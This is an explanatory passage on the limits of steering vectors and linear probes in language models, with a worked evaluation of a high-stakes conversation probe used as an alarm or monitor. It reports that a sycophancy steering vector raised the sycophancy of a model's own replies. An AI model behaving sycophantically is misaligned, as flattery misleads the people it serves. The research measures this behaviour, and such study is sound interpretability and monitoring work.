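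Steering can also fail on individual inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested mean-difference vectors on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering made the intended answer less likely in about a third of cases, ranging from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets.

Two measurements on the training activations predicted which datasets would produce reliable steering. The first is the average cosine between the mean difference and the differences for individual pairs. The second is the gap between the two classes' average scores along the mean difference, divided by their typical standard deviation. Steering worked better when the individual differences pointed in similar directions and the classes overlapped less. Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave different directions but similar reliability,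 which suggests that much of the problem lies in how the model represents the behaviour.

However, reliable steering does not show that a direction represents a single feature. If every pair differed in truth and formality by the same amounts, all the differences would point the same way and the average cosine would be 1, even though the vector contained both features.

In the less steerable datasets, the classes often overlapped along the mean difference but not along directions from trained classifiers. This does not show that a cleaner direction was available, because the classifiers had 1,000 training activations in 4,096 dimensions and could have separated those activations even if the labels had been random.

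Researchers must also decide which effect of steering matters. Bajwa and Poesio tested whether steering changed the model's judgement of a transcript and whether it changed the model's own replies. Adding the mean-difference direction for sycophancy at a strength of 1 made the model less likely to judge an arithmetic transcript sycophantic. But it raised the sycophancy of the model's own replies from about 1 to 9.42 out of 10, as scored by another language model. The replies also became much less coherent, so the effect may not be useful.

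Removing a direction from the activations tests whether the model uses it. If behaviour doesn't change, the model may not need the direction, or it may have the same information elsewhere. A change in behaviour may come from other features that the removed vector included. The change is easier to interpret if researchers also remove random directions for comparison and measure unrelated abilities.

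### One probe, three decisions

The logistic regression probe for high stakes is meant to recognize conversations where a model's advice could have serious consequences. Its AUROC fell from 0.993 on similar texts to 0.774 on real conversations with several turns.

**As an alarm**, the probe is too weak to use alone. If scores in both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.774 means that a threshold with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate catches about 10 per cent of high-stakes conversations, compared with about 87 per cent for an AUROC of 0.993. Among 10,000 conversations of which 100 are high-stakes, the probe would catch about 10 and raise 99 false alarms. It could still be used to choose which conversations to check first with a classifier that needs more compute. At a 20 per cent false-alarm rate, it would pass on about 59 per cent of the high-stakes conversations.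 Before using it this way, a developer should retrain it on conversations like those it will monitor and compare it with a text classifier that needs little compute.

The direction is a poor choice **as a steering vector**. On the real conversations, adding it at a strength of 2 shifted the model's judgement of the stakes by 0.32 of the gap between low- and high-stakes conversations, compared with 1.34 for the mean difference. Neither direction had much effect on the model's own replies to those conversations, though the mean difference made them less coherent. The mean difference is the better candidate for further work, but a developer would need to find a setting where it changes replies and then measure its side effects.

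**As an explanation**, the probe does not yet support the claim that the model has a direction for stakes and acts on it. One training pair contrasts a request to help design a park with an urgent request about a dam that might fail. The two requests differ in topic and tone as well as stakes. A researcher could test the probe on calm requests with serious consequences and urgent requests about trivial matters. They could then fit an encoding probe with stakes, urgency and topic as separate features, and steer along the fitted direction for stakes. If the original probe's scores followed urgency in these tests, the probe might still help sort conversations, but it would be wrong to call its direction a stakes direction.
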